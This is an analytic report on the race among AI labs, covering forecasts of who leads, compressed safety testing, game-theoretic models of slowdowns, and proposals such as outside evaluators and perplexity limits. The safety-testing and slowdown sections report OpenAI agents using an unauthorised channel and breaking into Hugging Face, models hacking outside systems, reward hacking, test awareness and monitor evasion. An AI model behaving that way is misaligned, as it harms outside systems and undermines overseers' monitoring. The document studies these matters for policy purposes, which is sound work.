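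Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. It has a commercial interest, but the objection is fair. A contest against live opponents is better evidence. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup.

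FutureSearch, which had expected the Gemini 4 flagship in June 2027, seven months late, came fifth. Skilled forecasters can predict further ahead than others, but only to a point. A 2015 study found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away about as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Questions like which firm will lead in chat depend mostly on launches that labs keep secret, so even very skilled forecasters have little to work with.

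Underestimating overall progress need not spoil a forecast of which lab will lead, because the error affects every lab about equally. But the gaps between labs are tiny compared with a year's progress. The best ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, and in August GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were less than one point apart. A forecaster could predict the year's progress to within 5% and still not know which of the two would be ahead.

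### What executives promised

Executives know more than outsiders about their own models, so their dated promises ought to be good forecasts. These are ones with a clear enough date to score:

| Who and when | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 17 January 2025 | o3-mini in about two weeks | Kept, two weeks later |
| Altman, February 2025 | o3 will not come out separately | Reversed in April, when o3 came out |
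| Pichai, 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro in June | Missed, and still not out on 22 July |
| Anthropic, 22 September 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 in the coming weeks | Kept on 7 October |
| Musk, 10 November 2026 | Grok 5 will pass Claude Opus 5.5 in two or three months | Open until 10 February 2027 |
| Anthropic's published timeline | AI that improves itself in early 2027 | Open |

The promises that came true were about finished models a few weeks from release. Pichai also made his promise only weeks ahead, but Google was still working on the model. A dated announcement is therefore most reliable when the lab says the model is finished.

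Musk's prediction is harder to get right because it concerns a rival's product as well as his own, but its target is easier to reach than it sounds. Opus 5.5 wasn't Anthropic's strongest model when Musk spoke, since Fable 5.2 had come out the day before. In chat, xAI's best model had 1,495 points in March and Opus 5.5 has 1,507 now, so Grok 5 could pass it with a modest improvement. In coding, Grok 5 would have much further to go, and matching Opus 5.5 would still leave it 107 points behind Fable 5.2. Musk's prediction could therefore come true on time without xAI leading in anything.

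Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic as a group. Events they predicted in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. If Musk's estimate of two or three months also takes one to three times as long, the date falls between January and August 2027, by which time Anthropic will probably have replaced Opus 5.5.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own predictions, had more success with a prediction that named no winner. In 2024 it predicted that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests within a year, and DeepSeek R1 did. Some lab usually catches the leader, but it is much harder to predict a year ahead which one will.

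### What can be forecast

A given lab is almost certain to launch something within the next quarter. If OpenAI launched at random times, at its older average pace of once every eight weeks, the chance of at least one launch in 13 weeks would be 1 − 0.88¹³, or 81%. Its launches are more regular than that, and it made at least one in every quarter of 2026. The date itself is often predictable in the last days before a launch. According to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*, Polymarket gave GPT-5 a 75% chance of arriving by 10 August 2025, based on press leaks and Altman's hints. It arrived on 7 August.

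It is also reasonable to forecast which firm will lead a month from now. The 78-day rule puts Google's chance of leading in chat on 31 December 2026 at 79%, and Arena's own history puts it at 88%. Google's lead is a little safer because it has three models at the top of the leaderboard. A rival has to beat the best of them, and a correction to any one score wouldn't be enough to remove Google from first place. About 85% seems right, unless a rival's flagship model appears on Arena before Christmas.

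Predicting a particular model's release date several months ahead is mostly guesswork, and so is predicting which lab will lead in a year. Over a year, the current leader's advantage barely affects the forecast, and the best guide is how often each lab has led before. In chat, Anthropic won eight of the last 15 recorded months and Google won seven. On ECI, OpenAI led for 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. Forecasters therefore have to choose a ranking first, and that choice matters more than which company they then pick.

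Some popular questions can't be scored because their terms are undefined. IBTimes Australia asked in October which lab would "win" the AI race in 2027 and found that none of the labs had defined winning. It could mean having the most paying users, a model that passes a test the others fail, or the fewest problems with regulators, and a different lab could come first on each.

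## What the race does to safety testing and to proposals to slow down

At the current rate of progress, a lab that spends six extra weeks testing a finished model gives up roughly 1.6 points on ECI. That is more than the gap between the two leading models in August, so a lab can lose first place by testing for longer than its rivals.

### Testing time

The clearest evidence that labs respond to this pressure concerns OpenAI. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which came out that month. People familiar with the process said testing had become less thorough as OpenAI hurried to keep its lead. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

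OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it was confident in its checks for catastrophic risks. Automation saves time on known tests, because a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. It helps less with abilities nobody has thought to test for, which may include those that took two months to find in GPT-4.

A lab can launch often and still test each model for a long time if it tests several at once. OpenAI has recently released a version every eight weeks. To test each one for six months, as it did with GPT-4, it would have needed at least three in testing at any time, and it would have been building new versions on top of ones it had not finished checking.

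Labs sometimes publish their safety documents late, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much testing a model had. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later, just as o3 took first place on ECI. Google said it had tested the model and considered the release experimental, but by then anybody could use it in the Gemini app. OpenAI's deep research agent was on sale for about three weeks before its safety document appeared. A late document doesn't prove that the lab rushed its tests, but until it appears, customers have to take the lab's word about the testing.

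The industry has also resisted longer waits set by the government. A draft order from May 2026 would have given American officials 90 days to examine powerful models before release. Donald Trump signed a version that gave them 30 days after the industry and David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the signed scheme as voluntary. Ninety days is nearly twice as long as the median model leads ECI, so the labs had reason to object. But if all of them had faced the same wait, it would have done little to change which lab was ahead.

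Labs have been more careful with their most capable models this year. According to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In late September, OpenAI abandoned the launch of GPT-6 Astra's successor after the model did worse in safety tests, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Seven weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which may or may not be a corrected version of the same model.

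These delays are much longer than the few days that some testers had with o3, so labs do sometimes hold back a release despite competition. But both labs that did so were in the lead. Amodei says Anthropic was several months ahead when it held Mythos back, and a four-month delay would be much harder for a lab in fourth place.

Longer tests before release would not have prevented this year's worst incident, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had not yet been released. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

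### Safety rules with exceptions for rivals

Some labs' safety rules explicitly account for competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

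The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Google reasons that they would protect society only if all the relevant labs had similar ones.

Anthropic was stricter at first. The 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says that Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, the impression that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never firmly committed to this in public. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each later ranked first on ECI.

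The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy drops the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included this in a list of complaints about the company. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks that other considerations forced several of them.

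The argument for such exceptions is that one lab's caution achieves little once a rival has released an equally dangerous model. If anybody can already get help with a weapon from one chatbot, a second that gives the same help adds less danger than the first did. But each lab decides for itself when a rival's model is dangerous enough to justify an exception. If three labs all have such an exception, the least careful one can end up setting the standard for the other two.

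### What one careful lab can achieve

Gan's model of the race quantifies the idea that one lab's caution achieves little. It follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing to use for making models stronger. A higher share gets the lab to the end sooner but leaves less time for safety research, and that research makes every later model less dangerous. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the second half of the progress takes only about 3 of them but accounts for three-quarters of the danger.

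A lab gains in two ways from finishing a month earlier:

- Money that arrives sooner is worth more. Gan puts this at 0.25% of the lab's expected value per month.
- The lab becomes more likely to win the main commercial prize. With a year's head start over two level rivals, its chance rises from 33% to 55%. For a lab that is level with its rivals, one month is worth another 2.5%.

The total is 2.75% a month. The lab has to weigh this against the danger, which Gan measures as the total hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates over the whole period. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but the lab that speeds up counts only its own loss, which is a third of the combined loss. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard by 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points.

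A rule that sets the same speed for everyone changes the sum. Nobody gains ground on anybody else, so the prize no longer rewards speed, and the rule takes all three labs' losses into account. A month's delay is then worth having if it lowers the total hazard by only 0.25 points. The results differ enormously:

| Case | Computing spent on stronger models | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
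|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | — | 57% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab holding back alone achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. Its rivals slow down a little, presumably because they have one fewer serious competitor, but they still finish quickly. The rule's share of 0.06% is so low because computing capacity doubles every six months in the model, so labs that halve their research share from 50% to 25% finish only four months later.

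The number of labs also matters. Two labs spend 11% of their computing on the race and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four or five labs, the share rises to its upper limit of 95% and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%.

#### Which numbers are assumptions

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of labs. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on stronger models, and adjusts the strength of competition until the model reproduces that share. The model can therefore show how much a common rule would slow the labs down if they race at this speed, but not whether they do.

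The 69-month result depends on those inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 points, compared with 69 in the main case. If the chance is below about 12%, the labs do not race at the assumed speed, however strong the competition. In surveys, the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparison is less unfavourable to the model than it appears, but the table is not reliable for a reader who finds 75% far too high.

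The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff. A lab that puts 95% of its computing into research and 5% into safety has none left to serve customers, which no real lab would accept. Revenue could push labs toward less research, because serving customers takes up chips, or toward more, because a lab with a weaker model loses customers.

In one variant, every lab publishes each discovery about capability immediately, and the race stops because nobody can get ahead. Open-weight releases fall well short of this because they come after a delay and labs keep some of their research private.

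### Why hidden progress makes a slowdown harder

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and never react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment and find that a slowdown can sometimes hold without a law. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the stronger firm's models stay within what that knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely the further the models get ahead of safety knowledge.

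If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing doesn't make sense for either, and a firm that gets ahead pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If it is in between, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In that case, the threat of a future race can keep both slow.

The threat works only if each firm can see the other speeding up. Suppose both firms agree to go at half speed, in step with safety knowledge, and one secretly goes at full speed. Each month, it gains half a month of progress on its rival. It will be about two weeks ahead when the rival finds out if its new models become visible after a month, but three months ahead if they stay internal for six. A longer gap between internal and public models therefore makes cheating more rewarding and a slowdown harder to sustain.

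On the best evidence, the real gap is some weeks to a few months. With a three-month gap, the cheat in this example gets six weeks ahead, easily enough to take first place on ECI. A rival would find out sooner if outside inspectors could see internal models, even if the models stayed private.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that safety knowledge advances by itself. If researchers learn about safety mainly by studying the strongest AI models, slowing their development also slows safety research.

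### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Amodei thought for years that a slowdown was pointless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

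Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors since about this summer. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the break-in. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet.

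The essay came out on 12 September 2026, six days after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns in an essay named *An Alien Mind*. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the lab follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
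2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Under this plan, labs would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and the evaluators would confirm it. Amodei wants labs to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time. He also wants tighter controls on chips for China and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

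The other chiefs answered quickly. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis endorsed the essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk accepted the whole plan. Altman took up the first step, and Musk committed to nothing.

Governments were less welcoming. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

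Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. If all the labs slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead, so it is reasonable to suspect self-interest. That suspicion is a weaker argument against the plan itself, because a leader would be unlikely to agree to a slowdown that made it lose its lead. Outside evaluators are also the part of the plan that protects Anthropic's position least.

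In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends being in front. He says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies usually become interested in the practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company but admits that being ahead also speeds up everyone else. Gan's result gives some support to this worry, since one lab's good example does little to slow its rivals.

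### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The signatories agreed that each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. The companies will also meet regularly to develop safety standards.

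Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, and Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties and no supervising agency. The companies also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the six companies promised less than they had asked for earlier that month and that they already had all four layers in place. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

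The accord also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing, the labs would also raise their spending on stronger models from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%. The 54% figure is too pessimistic, because spending 25% on safety and 75% on stronger models again leaves no computing for customers. But the basic point holds, because a lab that passes its audits still gains as much as before from getting ahead.

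#### The charge that it is a cartel

Critics of the chiefs' informal agreement to slow down called it a cartel, according to IBTimes Australia. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit sales or competition so that all of them earn more. Competition authorities are suspicious of any regular meeting between rivals, and Gan, citing Crowell & Moring, notes that the meetings planned under the agreement may raise antitrust concerns.

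Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. The commission has also opened an investigation into several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). AI Central similarly argues that if Congress turns the accord's four layers into law, the big labs will already comply, while smaller companies and makers of open-weight models will have to pay for auditors and committees they don't have.

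So far the labs have not behaved like a cartel. Anthropic and OpenAI both cut their flagship prices in November and have released models rapidly since September. An enforceable limit on speed would be more like a cartel agreement. Gan's common rule is the speed that maximises the labs' combined payoff, which is also how economists describe a cartel's choice, and it leaves out customers' interests.

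Whether such a rule is good for the public therefore depends on the danger. If racing carries a large chance of catastrophe, customers gain far more from a slowdown than they lose by waiting for better models. If the danger is small, the rule protects the labs from competition while everyone else waits longer for little benefit. Amodei's proposal to involve governments partly addresses this problem, because officials could approve safety standards while still forbidding agreements about prices.

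### Limiting models by how well they predict text

A speed limit needs a way of measuring speed. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed perplexity, in an essay that Altman described as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, then:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*)

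A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% scores 0.69. The table gives the levels that Pachocki published, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports them. The second column converts them into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

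| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transform hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 (an internal model) | 47% | Solve long-standing open problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could have guessed in advance which ability would appear at which level. He wants labs to promise not to go below an agreed level of perplexity until they can monitor their models better, for example with a successor to the programs that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The limit could apply before anybody has used a model, because a lab can measure perplexity during training.

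Pachocki also listed weaknesses of perplexity as a safety metric. Labs train and test on different texts, OpenAI's own figures come from its internal code, and step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without changing their perplexity. No other developer had agreed to the proposal when The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reported it.

The weakness on reasoning is serious. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were almost level on OpenAI's graph, despite being almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have stopped very little of the progress that labs made through the end of 2025. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity is a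 better guide to progress now than it was two years ago.

#### The proposals of 30 November

OpenAI turned the idea into a broader proposal on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. They argue that people could lose control of even a system with the right goals if they could no longer understand what it was doing.

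InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety, and had lost ground to competitors as a result. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep a careful lab from falling behind a careless one, as in Gan's model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's perplexity figures.

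A few hours earlier, Amodei had published the second part of his essay. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has voluntarily moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to make every lab wait 60 to 90 days.

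#### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published the same kind of figures for Claude and argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. Most of the recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining score, but they are 10 points apart on Anthropic's private version of ECI. OpenAI's models make the problem even clearer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

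| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's version of ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thinks labs could easily game the measure. For example, a lab might leave some useful data out of pretraining and add it afterwards, keeping its score above the limit without making the finished model less capable.

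Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat for high scores when the rewards are badly designed. In Anthropic's tests, bad behaviour falls as models get larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits that this evidence is hard to interpret, because stronger models are also better at noticing when somebody is testing them.

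The two scientists disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning and had proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan wants to judge finished models on tests such as ECI, check directly whether they can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, and delay the internal use of new models. A limit that combines both approaches seems more sensible than one based on either alone, because perplexity can give an early warning and tests of the finished model can catch what pretraining scores miss.

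Kaplan's figures also raise doubts about limits on training compute. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, so a limit at that level would miss many of them.

### Launches since the calls to slow down

The labs have released models at least as quickly since September as they did before. OpenAI launched models on five days in the first eight months of 2026 and on five more between 1 September and 18 November, about three times the earlier monthly rate.

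| Company | What its leaders did in September | Later launches |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed the slowdown and signed the accord | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI | Altman backed the slowdown, and Brockman signed the accord | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Google | Hassabis backed the slowdown, and Pichai signed the accord | Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon |
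| Meta | Zuckerberg signed the accord | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full |

The usual defence is that releasing cheaper models below the frontier doesn't break the promise. Nolan accepts this for the launches of 22 September, because neither company's models were a major step up in capability. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 performed about as well as its existing flagship, Fable 5.1, at a lower price. It also said that Opus 5.5 had undergone the company's most rigorous alignment testing so far, been evaluated by outside groups, and had the same level of safeguards as Fable 5.1. Cheaper models still contribute to the race, because their revenue pays for the next flagship.

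The defence doesn't apply to November's launches, because OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra as its new frontier model and Fable 5.2 is well ahead of Opus 5.5 on Arena's coding index. Amodei can still say he kept his word, because he asked labs to take enough time over safety, not to stop launching. By that standard, the number of launches is weak evidence of a broken promise, and how fast the labs are improving their internal models matters more.

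On 5 November, METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, published a study that found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed much of the study's detail before publication, partly to avoid showing rivals how to speed up. Pachocki has acknowledged that OpenAI's pretraining progress accelerated steeply in 2026.

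Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's six-week delay amounts to much, since nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market listing documents. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is probably real, because lying to investors would be a legal risk. Anthropic's shares, which began trading on 19 November, rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day.

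If the delay is real, six weeks is enough for Anthropic to lose first place when the leading models are this close, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have not promised to wait as well. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm in January whether the new training run starts when the company says it will.
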